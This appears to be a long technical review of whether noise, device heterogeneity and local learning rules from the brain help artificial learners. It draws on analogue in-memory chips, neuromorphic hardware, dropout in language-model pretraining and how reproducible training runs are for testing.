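If error signals travel back to a neuron, they must not mix with the signals the neuron is processing. In some theories of learning in the cortex, the two arrive on different branches of the neuron. Pyramidal cells have basal dendrites near the cell body, which receive much of the input from earlier areas, and a tuft of distant apical dendrites, where many signals from later areas arrive.

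William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported in 2025 that synapses on a neuron's apical and basal branches follow different rules. They imaged individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice over the days when the animals learned a movement. Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts, while apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with neighbouring synapses. When the researchers prevented the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened less but apical ones were unaffected.

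Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found a similar division in the auditory cortex. After mice learned to fear a sound, the sound evoked stronger responses in the tuft but not in the basal dendrites. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes another rule in the hippocampus, where one long electrical event in a dendrite can strengthen synapses that were active up to seconds before or after it, without repeated pairing.

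Feng and Du treat these findings as evidence that the brain learns in varied ways. The findings do rule out a single learning rule for the whole cell, and they make it more plausible that a neuron could handle two kinds of signal separately. But they do not show that the tuft receives errors. Strengthening synapses that are active together can store combinations of inputs, whereas an error signal would also have to specify when a synapse should weaken. The different rules are also a form of specialisation, like the different types of cell, rather than an irregularity that engineers would want to remove.

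### How far behind local rules are

How far local learning rules fall short of backpropagation depends on what counts as local. The weight mirror and the method of Kolen and Pollack use only signals available at each connection, and they come close to backpropagation on a hard visual task. They avoid copying weights, but they still send every neuron its own error through a second set of connections.

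Learning rules that rely on one broadcast number are much further behind backpropagation. They can match gradient-based methods when they adjust a large model that backpropagation has already trained, and they approach backpropagation's accuracy on handwritten digits with thousands of times more training. None has trained a leading language model from the start. It would therefore be wrong to say that brains compute well because they lack a central error signal, unless lacking one has some other advantage. The advantages usually proposed are resistance to damage and to forgetting.

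### Damage and forgetting

The best evidence of resistance to damage comes from evolution strategies. As Qiu and colleagues recount, Joel Lehman and colleagues trained a network with nearly 167,000 weights in 2018, using either evolution strategies or a method that estimates the gradient from tiny changes. Random alterations to the weights did less harm to the networks trained with evolution strategies, as the mathematics predicts. Evolution strategies maximise the average score of randomly altered copies of a network. For noise of variance σ², that average is about the original's score minus ½σ²S, where S is the total curvature. Training therefore favours settings where S is small and alterations do little harm.

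However, the advantage comes from the size of the noise, because both methods worked without backpropagation. An engineer could add the same noise to the weights while training with backpropagation and expect a similar benefit. The advantage also does not appear everywhere. In Dailey and colleagues' tests, random changes hardly affected the language model's average score before fine-tuning, but the same changes clearly lowered it after 100 rounds of evolution strategies. This does not show that the training made the model fragile, because a model that solves few puzzles has a low score that cannot fall much further, but it gives no sign of extra robustness either.

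Hoy and colleagues compared forgetting under evolution strategies and a gradient-based method. They trained copies of one language model on four tasks in turn, using one method or the other, then tested the copies' general knowledge and ability to follow instructions.

| Test | Before training (%) | After four tasks, evolution strategies (%) | After four tasks, gradient-based method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
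| General knowledge | 77.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Following instructions | 79.7 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

Evolution strategies lost more general knowledge and the gradient-based method lost some ability to follow instructions, so neither was better overall. But evolution strategies also forgot earlier tasks badly when they ran for 300 rounds on each task instead of 100. The random walk is a likely cause, since weight changes that barely affect the current task may matter for another.

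Random change may be more useful for adapting to a new task than for keeping an old one. *A dynamic connectome supports the emergence of stable computational function* (2017) simulates a network whose synapses appear, disappear and change strength at random, with reward favouring the changes that help. When the researchers reversed which groups of neurons moved a lever up and down, the network regained its earlier performance after about eight simulated hours. A version that could not form new connections learned the first task but did not recover after the switch. The study compared networks with and without rewiring, so it does not show that a random search for new connections is better than a directed one.

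The networks of Schug and colleagues retained earlier tasks better than ordinary networks did, but they learned from gradients, so the result is not a test of local rules. To find out whether local learning itself protects a network against losing units, researchers would have to train the same network with a local rule and with backpropagation until both versions were equally accurate, then remove the same share of units from each. They would also need a third version trained by backpropagation with dropout, since dropout already makes networks more tolerant of missing units.

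## Computing on imprecise hardware

Engineers can usually remove a network's noise after training, because digital chips give the same result every time. Some experimental chips compute with continuous currents instead of ones and zeros, and their parts fluctuate and differ from one another. A network running on such a chip has to cope with the resulting errors all the time, as a brain does. If brain-like tolerance of irregularity is useful anywhere in engineering, it should be useful here. Engineers accept the errors because these chips may use far less energy, and saving energy is also the usual explanation for the brain's unreliable synapses.

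### Multiplying with currents

Most of the work in a large network consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. An ordinary computer keeps the weights in memory and has to fetch them, which can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. Analogue in-memory computing avoids the fetching by doing the arithmetic where the weights are. Each weight is the conductance G of a tiny device, which measures how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, a voltage V across the device produces a current GV. If many devices feed one output wire, their currents add up, so the wire carries

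I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ,

the same weighted sum that a unit in an artificial network computes. Conductance cannot be negative, so each weight is usually the difference between two devices. A grid of 512 rows and 512 columns performs 262,144 multiplications at once.

The devices are usually memristors, components whose resistance changes in response to electrical pulses and stays changed when the power is off. One common kind, phase-change memory, contains a speck of material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. Pulses set how much of the material is in each state.

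*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of error in analogue hardware. Programming a device never gives exactly the intended conductance. This error lasts, so it is a form of heterogeneity, which chip designers call device mismatch. Read noise makes the current fluctuate from one use to the next. Converters round the currents, often to 64 or 256 levels, when turning them back into digital numbers. Each extra bit of precision multiplies the power and area that analogue circuits need.

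Phase-change devices also drift, losing conductance over time. If conductance falls as t^(−0.05), a typical rate, a device keeps 57 per cent of its one-second value after a day. A single correction factor cannot undo this for every device because devices drift at different rates. Over the same day, a device with an exponent of 0.04 keeps 63 per cent and one with 0.06 keeps 51 per cent.

### Measured accuracy and energy

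Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, tested an IBM chip with 35 million phase-change devices. On a 12-keyword speech recognition task, a network running on the chip scored 86.14 per cent, against 86.75 per cent in software. They chose this network partly because it fits the chip, though the benchmark's standard network reaches 90 per cent. A much larger speech model, with 45 million weights spread over five chips, reached 98.1 per cent of its software accuracy without retraining. They kept one of its layers digital because it was too sensitive to errors.

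Part of this accuracy came from cancelling errors that stay the same between readings. Suppose two devices store a weight of 1 as the difference between their conductances, 5 and 4, and the circuit reads the first 2 per cent too high and the second 2 per cent too low. An input of 1 then gives 5.10 − 3.92 = 1.18. If the chip also stores the weight with its sign reversed and multiplies that result by −1, the same errors give 0.82, and the average is exactly 1. This method needs twice as many devices and reduces read noise much less, because that noise differs between the two readings.

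The IBM chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's A100, a widely used digital AI chip, has a rated peak of 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 400 watts, or about 1.6 trillion per joule. This suggests a roughly eightfold advantage, but the comparison is loose because real programs seldom reach the A100's peak, and the IBM figure leaves out the digital processors and working memory that a finished product would need. The often-quoted advantage of 40 to 140 times covers a whole system, but it comes from a simulation that assumed several features nobody had yet built. Ambrogio and colleagues tested two of them. Büchel and colleagues cite a projection that three-dimensional memory could give a thousandfold advantage for some language models.

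A small share of digital operations can account for most of a system's energy use. Suppose an analogue operation takes a hundredth of the energy of a digital one. If 1 per cent of the operations stay digital, the system uses about 50 times less energy than a fully digital one, rather than 100. If 10 per cent stay digital, it uses about 9 times less. In the large speech model, about 99 per cent of the operations ran on the analogue grids. Language models are harder to run this way because they multiply many pairs of numbers that both change with every input, so neither number can be stored in a device beforehand.

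### Averaging over silicon neurons

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons and synapses more closely, often with analogue circuits that send spikes. *Brain-inspired methods for achieving robust computation in heterogeneous mixed-signal neuromorphic processing systems* (Zendrikov, Solinas and Indiveri, 2023) measured how much such neurons differ on a chip called DYNAP-SE. The 256 neurons in one block shared the same settings, yet their time constants varied by 18 per cent and their synaptic strengths by 14 to 30 per cent.

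They then sent the same regular train of spikes to all 256 neurons and compared the average firing rates of groups of different sizes. The differences between groups shrank roughly as one over the square root of the group size, as expected for independent errors. They estimate that groups of 8 or 16 neurons, averaged over 100 to 200 milliseconds, give the equivalent of 8-bit precision, and that 14 bits requires 128 neurons.

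These estimates look generous. If single neurons differ by 10 to 20 per cent, the average of 16 is still off by 2.5 to 5 per cent. That is only four or five bits by the usual count, in which each bit halves the error. Reducing a 15 per cent spread to one part in 256, or eight bits, would take about 1,500 neurons. The paper probably uses a looser definition of a bit.

Averaging is also a wasteful remedy for mismatch, because mismatch lasts. A neuron that fires too fast will keep doing so, and averaging over a longer time does not help. Measuring each neuron's error once and correcting for it would save neurons but need extra memory and circuits. Designers of in-memory chips similarly measure the error on each output wire and adjust for it.

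Zendrikov and colleagues also found a use for mismatch. They sent the same irregular spikes, about 100 a second, to 16 neurons that could each fire at most about 40 times a second. No single neuron could follow the input, but the group's average did. Identical neurons would tend to fire and rest together, as in Gast and colleagues' simulations, and so miss the same inputs. However, the theory that Zendrikov and colleagues cite requires only that the neurons start in different states. Identical neurons that started in different states might do as well, at least until their shared input synchronized them, but this chip's neurons can't be made identical to test this.

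Another method is competition between groups. Zendrikov and colleagues connected 16 groups so that neighbours excited one another and all the groups shared a source of inhibition. Given two inputs of 100 and 70 spikes a second, the network kept the stronger and almost completely suppressed the weaker. Digital logic stays accurate in a similar way, by pushing every signal back to a standard level before errors can build up. The drawback is that the network loses information about the weaker input.

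### Preparing a network for a noisy chip

Engineers can also prepare the network for the errors it will meet. During training, Büchel and colleagues replaced each weight w with

w + γ·w_max·τ,

where τ is a fresh random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, w_max is the largest weight feeding the same output, and γ is 0.02 to 0.03. The noise depends on the largest weight because the devices have a limited range, so one very large weight squeezes the rest into a small part of it. If the largest weight is 1 and a typical one is 0.1, a γ of 0.025 makes the typical weight vary by 25 per cent.

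They applied this to two language models, Phi-3-mini (more than three billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion). They didn't have the original training text, so they had each model generate up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained a noisy copy to imitate the original's predictions on that text. Under simulated noise based on real chips, the copies did about as well as versions of the models with weights rounded to 16 levels.

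Models trained to cope with rounding did not cope with noise. Büchel and colleagues think this is because rounding produces the same error every time, so the network adapts to those particular errors. Models trained with noise, however, also worked well when rounded for digital chips. Random errors therefore have an advantage in training, but once the network is on the chip, noise still only lowers its accuracy.

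The training may be unnecessary. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, store the same weights in a form less sensitive to errors. Suppose one input feeds four outputs with weights of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their method mixes the outputs in a fixed way, so that the chip stores 2, 2, 2 and 2, and a digital circuit undoes the mixing afterwards. This halves the largest weight. If that weight set the scale, the error in every weight on that scale is also halved, and undoing the mixing does not enlarge the error. They also subtract each input's average before the input reaches the chip and add back the average's known effect digitally.

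The table gives the percentage of correct answers in their simulations. The figures for training with noise come from earlier work, whose conditions they tried to reproduce, so small differences mean little.

| Network | Unprepared | Trained with noise | Remixed, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images), phase-change memory | 61.3 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-50 (images), resistive memory | 58.1 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
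| Phi-3-mini (language) | 72.9 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language) | 36.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

A fixed rearrangement with no randomness recovers most of what training with noise does. This suggests that these networks need protection from the chip's errors, and that noise in training is only one way to provide it. The method adds less than 1 per cent more operations, but the extra ones are digital. If a digital operation took 100 times the energy of an analogue one, an extra 1 per cent would take as much energy as all the analogue operations. The real figure should be lower because the extra operations are mostly additions, which take less energy than multiplications.

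### The largest models so far

In March 2026, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* reported that earlier analogue studies used language models with one to three billion weights. By November, Karfakis and Gupta had simulated Phi-4, which has 14 billion, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters. Without preparation for this hardware, the model averaged 27.0 per cent on four multiple-choice tests one day after programming, which is close to guessing. Their method raised this to 72.2 per cent, against 74.4 for the digital original. Larger models recovered better than smaller ones, which is encouraging for the approach.

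Tests on physical chips have used much smaller networks, with fewer than 50 million weights in those that Büchel and colleagues list. Ambrogio and colleagues fitted about nine million weights of a speech model on a chip. At that density, Phi-4 would need about 1,500 chips. Simulations also include only the errors that their designers know about, so these accuracy figures are provisional until someone builds the hardware.

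Training on such chips is harder than running a finished network, because the error signals are noisy too and the devices can take only a limited number of values. If a device's smallest step is 0.01 and training calls for a change of 0.001, the device's value stays the same. The method in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) saves up small changes until they are large enough to apply. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones, in models of up to eight billion weights. Local learning rules could help because they let each part adjust to its own flaws. Spike-based alignment learning already tolerates differences between components.

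The kind of model matters too. Diffusion language models revise a whole passage over several rounds instead of fixing one word at a time. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found that errors in the weights harm them less than they harm ordinary language models. The paper attributes the difference to diffusion models settling on words later, when more context is available, rather than to noise averaging out over the rounds.

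### Device noise as a defence

In all these cases, a chip with the same energy use and no errors would be better. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) report a possible exception in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*. They trained an image-recognition network with simulated noise and ran it on a real phase-change chip. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 84.3 per cent, about 4 percentage points lower than in software. But adversarial examples fooled the chip less often than they fooled the software network or a digital version with 4-bit weights.

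Much of that protection did not depend on the chip's noise. Training with noise already made the software network harder to fool, and the 4-bit digital version was harder still, although each always gave the same answer to the same input. In simulations of the chip, errors that stayed fixed after programming protected the network as much as errors that changed at every reading, when both lowered accuracy equally. The chip's protection may therefore come largely from the attacker not knowing its exact weights. When the researchers gave the attacker full access to the chip, which let it estimate those weights, the attacks worked better, but still less well than on digital hardware.

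Lammie and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as devices improve, and suggest designers could then add noise on purpose. They would need to show that it works better than other defences that also lower accuracy by about 4 points.

### Chips that need their noise

In August 2026 a team led by Kim Kyung-min at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, announced an artificial neuron that uses electrical noise to produce spikes. Changing a memristor's resistance also changes the size and pattern of its noise, the journalist 정 (2026) explains in *버리던 반도체 '잡음' 이용, '인공 뉴런' 개발*. The circuit amplifies this noise into random spikes, and the incoming signal changes their probability. A low resistance suits slow signals, such as body movements, and a high resistance suits fast ones, such as speech. The two settings cover 0.4 to 10 hertz and 20 hertz to 8 kilohertz respectively, according to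 박 (2026) in *반도체 소자 잡음 증폭…특정 신호 추출 성공*.

Using the neuron's spikes, a classifier identified 94.8 per cent of movements in one standard data set and 95.0 per cent of spoken digits in another. Ordinary software reached about 96 per cent in the studies that introduced the two data sets, so the noisy neuron comes close to a digital baseline but does not beat it. Neither news report gives an energy figure, although the device was built to save energy in watches and small sensors, and neither mentions a comparison with a noise-free neuron. Neurons with different fixed thresholds, or a regular wave added to the input, could also turn a smooth signal into spikes.

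Noise is more clearly useful in machines that search or sample. In 2020 Fuxi Cai, Suhas Kumar and colleagues built a Hopfield network from memristors to solve problems such as dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Noise in the memristors moves the network out of solutions that are good but not the best, as Maass suggested noise does in networks of spiking neurons. But an ordinary computer can do the same with pseudo-random numbers, so the gain from device noise is the energy saved by not generating them.

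A fair energy comparison would include the amplifiers and converters and measure energy per answer rather than per random number, since one answer can take thousands of samples.

A sampling chip also needs precise parts. Suppose a device should spike half the time because its noise is equally likely to fall above or below a threshold. If the threshold drifts down by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the probability of a spike rises from 50 to 54 per cent, and taking more samples will not correct the error. The chip can use its noise, but it still has to correct for drift and mismatch.

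## Whether to build these features into artificial learners

Imprecise chips come with noise and mismatch, but on a digital computer both are optional, and researchers disagree about whether to add them. Some want machines that copy the brain's irregular physics. Others want to work out what each irregularity does and reproduce its effect on digital computers, where they can control its strength. Still others would leave biology out and rely on scale, data and exact gradients.

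### Copying the physics

Feng and Du want engineers to copy the brain's physics, arguing that digital signals throw away fine detail and that networks of identical units lose the benefits of specialised cells. They point to Loihi, an Intel chip whose units communicate by spikes, as a model for future hardware and credit it with a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency. But Loihi is a digital chip, and its energy savings come from computing only when a spike arrives, not from noise or uneven parts.

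Mattia Gazzola, an engineer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, goes further by joining living neurons to artificial components. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Gazzola describes this as a way to reach the creativity, curiosity and learning found even in simple animals.

The best argument for copying these features is that nobody knows which of the brain's properties matter, so an engineer who takes only the useful-looking ones may leave out something essential. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) accept part of this argument in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long review of how neuroscience might make AI safer. They warn that imitating only the brain's goals or its algorithms could miss details that make it robust. Copying could also save energy, since a digital computer uses energy to keep its parts exact and then uses more to generate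 random numbers.

Feng and Du accept that too much noise is harmful, and they link it to epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. They think the brain keeps its noise within a "beneficial noise window", partly through dopamine and other chemicals. If so, a machine that copies the noise also needs something to regulate it. To build that regulator, an engineer has to know what the noise is for, and may then find a simpler way to do the same job.

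### Copying the function

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, recommended taking inspiration from biology without simply copying it, according to Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017). LeCun and 26 other researchers later wrote *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which calls for more basic research on what AI can learn from the brain.

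Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that programmers can turn the brain's signalling molecules into equivalent algorithms. Ramaswamy's team found that artificial neurons learned better when they fired at different rates. But biological detail takes computing power, so Ramaswamy is looking for a "sweet spot" where the detail is worth the extra computation.

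Diffusion language models learn by filling in randomly masked words, and they overfit less than ordinary language models when text is scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) keeps the ordinary model and adopts only the useful mechanism from diffusion, training on many random versions of the same text.

An engineer who takes this approach can change the amount of noise, switch it off after training, and compare the results. But this only works if the function can be separated from the noise. In Findling and Wyart's experiments, the networks that had learned with noise in their units did worse without it.

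### Leaving the brain out

The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* (2025) that AI advanced by moving away from the brain. A decade ago, recurrent networks, with their brain-like feedback, seemed the natural choice for language. Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, replaced them. A transformer has no internal activity between steps and no measure of how much time has passed. It also multiplies two sets of activities together, which would be awkward for neurons. Buonomano expects AI and neuroscience to keep diverging, because digital computers allow a wider range of operations than neural circuits.

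Two researchers in the Quanta article also see AI as different in kind from a brain. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, describes the field as finding new routes to intelligence. Mac Shine, of the University of Sydney, prefers to treat artificial networks as a separate kind of information processor. Neither tells engineers to ignore biology.

The success of transformers is good evidence that a learner does not need the brain's irregularities to be powerful. It is weaker evidence that none of them would help, because transformers differ from recurrent networks in many ways. Buonomano himself lists dropout, modeled on synaptic failure, among the ideas AI took from neuroscience. To find out whether dropout helps, researchers have to train the same transformer with and without it.

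### Dropout in large language models

Dropout was first used at a rate of 0.5. The usual rate had fallen to 0.1 by 2018 and 2019, when the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were released, and developers report none for later open models such as LLaMA. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether developers were right to abandon it. They trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia on text that each model saw only once. Some models had no dropout, some had a rate of 0.1 or 0.3, and some had dropout only for the first 35 per cent of training.

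The models without dropout predicted held-out text best. They were also better at judging grammar and answering questions, and slightly better at recognising whether one sentence follows from another. Higher dropout rates did more harm. The largest model had only 1.4 billion weights, but developers of much bigger models had already chosen to train without dropout.

The earlier example of a unit with one weight shows why dropout stops helping. After n different examples and training noise of variance s, the unit's expected squared error on new inputs is

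(s² + 1/n)/(1 + s)²,

which is smallest when s = 1/n. With four examples, the best noise has a variance of 0.25, and with a million it has a variance of a millionth. Showing the unit the same four examples a thousand times does not change n, so the best dose depends on how much different data there is.

Liu and colleagues turned dropout back on when they fine-tuned BERT to answer questions, because that stage went through a small data set more than once. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already proposed a dropout rate of zero during the first pass through the data, rising with each later pass.

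### When models reread their data

Developers are running short of new text, so training models on the same text more than once has become common. Early large models mostly made one pass through their training text, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), and a widely cited rule held that returns fell off after about four. But Microsoft's Phi-4 team reported gains from up to 12 passes through synthetic text. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) found that a model's accuracy in mathematics rose for about 50 passes through a small set of mathematical text and then fell sharply.

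In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how much of it was repetition. They compared ordinary transformers with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights, or experts, and use only a few of them for each word. The mixture-of-experts models did better when trained on fresh text. Their performance began to suffer at four repetitions, compared with eight for ordinary models of the same active size, and by 32 repetitions they did worse than the ordinary models.

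Dropout harmed the mixture-of-experts models when the text was fresh and helped them a great deal when they had read it many times. With strong enough dropout, they beat ordinary models even at 64 repetitions. But no amount of dropout made repeated text as good as fresh text. Random noise in the choice of experts had no clear effect at any of the four levels tested, so the benefit of randomness depended on where it was added.

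Mixture-of-experts models are also a test of whether diversity helps. The choice of experts settled early in training, so each expert was trained repeatedly on the same small share of the text. This repetition made the models depend more on each expert, especially when there were many, and dropout reduced that dependence. In these models, dividing the work among specialised parts helped when data was plentiful but hurt when it was scarce.

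A method without randomness can have much of the same effect. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with many passes over only 100 million tokens. They varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The table gives the loss on new text, a measure of prediction error, for models with 257 million weights.

| Model | Weak weight decay | Strong weight decay |
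|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's random masking seems to give it a large advantage when decay is weak, but the ordinary model does as well or slightly better when decay is strong. The two losses are not exactly comparable because the diffusion model's is an upper bound. Xu and colleagues concluded that most of the earlier advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

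Training ordinary models on randomly masked text as well as clean text still lowered the loss at every model size, with all five random seeds. The gain was only about 0.03 for the largest models, compared with 0.46 from strong weight decay in the table. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. Masking takes two runs through the network per batch instead of one, so it makes sense only when text is scarcer than computing power. Jha and colleagues found that weight decay hardly mattered, possibly because they tried no setting above 0.4.

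### Training without randomness

Dropout is optional, but nearly all networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each update from a small random batch of examples. Many researchers once thought the resulting noise was why large networks work well on new data. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by calculating every update from all 50,000 pictures in a standard set.

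| Training method | Correct on new pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| Random batches of 128 | 95.70 |
| All pictures, same settings | 75.42 |
| All pictures, ten times as many passes, gentler schedule | 87.36 |
| The same, with a limit on the size of each update | 93.85 |
| The same, with a penalty and a higher learning rate | 95.68 |

The penalty in the last row comes from a mathematical analysis of what random batches do. On average they act as if training were minimising

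L + (τ/4m) Σ |g_b|²,

where L is the ordinary error, τ the learning rate, m the number of batches and g_b the gradient calculated from batch b. The average of |g_b|² equals the squared length of the overall gradient plus the spread of the batch gradients around it. Near the end of training the overall gradient is small, so the penalty mostly favours networks on which the batches agree. Adding simple random noise to the exact gradient did not close the gap. One kind lowered accuracy to 61 per cent and another raised it only to 79.

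Those networks still saw randomly shifted and mirrored pictures. Geiping and colleagues then replaced these with ten fixed versions of each picture, so only the starting weights were random, and reached 95.11 per cent accuracy. Training on random batches of the same fixed versions reached 95.20 per cent. The experiment covers one kind of task, and the method is impractical because it processed about 100 times as many pictures as ordinary training. Random batches are popular because they need less computation, but a calculation can reproduce their effect on learning.

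### Where randomness is standard

Almost every neural network needs random starting weights. If two units in a layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, backpropagation gives them identical corrections, so they stay identical throughout training. A small random difference at the start lets them take on different roles. Engineers need to add this form of heterogeneity only once, before training begins.

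Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for what it does, needs randomness throughout. To improve a language model's reasoning, developers have it produce several answers to the same question and score each one. In a simple version, training then changes the weights in proportion to

(R − R̄) × the gradient of log p,

where R is an answer's score, R̄ the average score and p the probability the model gave that answer. If every answer is the same, every R equals R̄ and the model learns nothing.

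Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.9. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would never find the right one. With eight random samples, it has a 57 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Developers can raise the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more equal. A temperature of 2 raises the probability of the right answer to 0.25 and the chance of finding it in eight tries to 90 per cent. But a model chooses its answers one word at a time, and if each word of a 500-word answer has a 1 per cent chance of ruining it, more than 99 per cent of answers will be ruined.

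Songbirds use variation in the same way, and they also have a dedicated source for it. The noise enters only when the model chooses its words, and the calculations of the probabilities beforehand and the gradient afterward are exact.

Current practice therefore fits no position perfectly. Developers of large models do not imitate noisy synapses, and they drop noise where it does not help. But they deliberately use randomness in amounts suited to its purpose, as researchers who want to copy the brain's functions recommend.

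### Costs for testing and audit

Digital noise is easier to manage than physical noise because it is repeatable. A program calculates its random numbers from a starting number, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. An auditor with the seed, the data and the program can in principle repeat a training run or a faulty answer. Geiping and colleagues note that, from the same starting weights, their fully deterministic training produces the same network every time, apart from rounding differences.

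Even those differences can matter. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. Computers that split a sum among thousands of processors may add the numbers in a different order each time, so repeating a large run exactly takes extra care and often extra time.

Physical noise has no seed, so replaying a failure on an analogue chip would require a record of how each of its millions of devices had fluctuated. Without that record, an investigator can only run the chip again and hope the failure recurs. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. After a repair, it takes another 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is now below 1 in 1,000.

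A deterministic system still needs broad testing, because it may fail on one in 1,000 slightly different inputs. But once testers have found a failure, they can reproduce it as often as they like.

Lasting differences between parts also make testing harder. Two analogue chips running the same network have different errors, so testing one does not fully test the other. Digital copies behave alike, so one test covers them all, but they also share every flaw. Suppose an unusual input has a 1 per cent chance of defeating any given system. Among 1,000 systems with independent flaws, about 10 will fail. If the systems are identical, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them will fail and a 99 per cent chance that none will. Despite the extra testing, diversity is valuable where a simultaneous failure would be much worse than scattered ones, as in a fleet of vehicles.

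Noise in training may also make a network harder to inspect or correct. Liu and colleagues used two editing methods to change facts stored in their BERT models. One succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, and the other worked equally well with or without it. The researchers suggest that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact, so an edit has to change all of them. That would also explain why dropout protects against damage, but the evidence comes from one method on one small model.

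Local learning raises different problems. If a device keeps learning after its developers have tested it, the test results gradually go out of date, and devices with different experiences become less alike. Feng and Du acknowledge that rules such as Hebb's have no overall objective, so an auditor has no single measure of what the system is learning to do. Exact training doesn't guarantee understanding either. As Buonomano notes, engineers know every weight in ChatGPT and still cannot say in detail how it works. They can at least read the weights, copy them, and run the same network again.

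### What a safety roadmap would copy

Mineault and colleagues assess eight ways neuroscience could make AI safer, including modeling the brain's sensory systems, training on brain recordings, simulating whole brains in detail, and using neuroscience tools to look inside AI systems. None of the eight is mainly about noise. They recommend copying the brain selectively, because humans are also biased, easily manipulated and capable of war. They most want to reproduce robust perception, cooperation, and the ability to understand what other people think.

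They also examined whether training a network to imitate brain activity protects it from adversarial examples. They used a small, robust artificial network in place of a brain and trained other networks to match its internal activity. With the least training data, networks under attack answered correctly 45 per cent of the time without this help and 62 per cent with it. Adversarial training reached 68 per cent, and combining the two added at most one percentage point. When they repeated the experiment on pictures and added noise to the activity being copied, the benefit shrank and eventually vanished.

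In this use, neural noise is an obstacle. Mineault and colleagues suggest building models of sensory areas partly to remove it from the recordings. They still hope understanding how brains achieve robust perception will inspire better algorithms, but they see only a narrow path from brain data directly to robust machines.

### Substitutes for each feature

Digital substitutes already serve most of the functions that researchers propose for the brain's irregularities. The biological form is most likely to be useful where energy, space or communication is limited.

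| Feature | Useful function | Digital substitute | Where the biological form might still win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Prevents overfitting when data is scarce; lets a learner try alternatives; supports guarantees against small changes to an input | Weight decay or dropout; sampling with a recorded seed; randomised smoothing | Low-power chips that search or sample, if using their own noise takes less energy than generating random numbers |
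| Heterogeneity | Gives units different roles; keeps some units useful in unfamiliar conditions | Random starting weights; trained offsets and time constants | Small spiking devices that receive signals at unpredictable speeds; groups of machines that must not all fail together |
| Local learning | Changes connections without sending a detailed error to each one | Backpropagation; evolution strategies for refining a trained model | Chips that must correct their own flaws, or keep learning where there is no room for a backward pass |

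Engineers have yet to confirm the possibilities in the last column. The case for local learning rests mainly on hardware, because local rules with a single broadcast signal scale much worse than backpropagation when training starts from scratch.

### What a fair test needs

A network with one of these features should be compared with a plain network of the same size, trained on the same data with the same computing budget. Otherwise any gain may come from extra capacity or training. *No Train No Gain* (2023) re-examined layer dropping, a method that skips randomly chosen layers during training, and found no gain. The earlier experiment had trained for 186 passes through its data, compared with 40 for the original BERT, and had not reported results for a plain network trained for fewer passes. Layer dropping may have helped there only by preventing the overfitting that the long training caused.

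The plain network also needs careful tuning. When Geiping and colleagues trained on unaltered pictures, their exact method scored 89.2 per cent, while random batches scored 84.3 with default settings and 90.1 after tuning. A comparison using only the defaults would have shown a false five-point advantage for the exact method. For the same reason, a noisy network should be compared with a noise-free one that has strong weight decay or a similar penalty, since otherwise a benefit of regularisation looks like a benefit of noise.

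Experimenters should try several doses, including zero, confirm the best one on new data, and repeat each run with different seeds. The accuracy of Geiping and colleagues' standard networks varied by about 0.1 points between runs. With one run each, the difference between two methods is uncertain by about 0.14 points, so a gain of 0.2 could easily be luck. With five runs each, the uncertainty falls to about 0.06.

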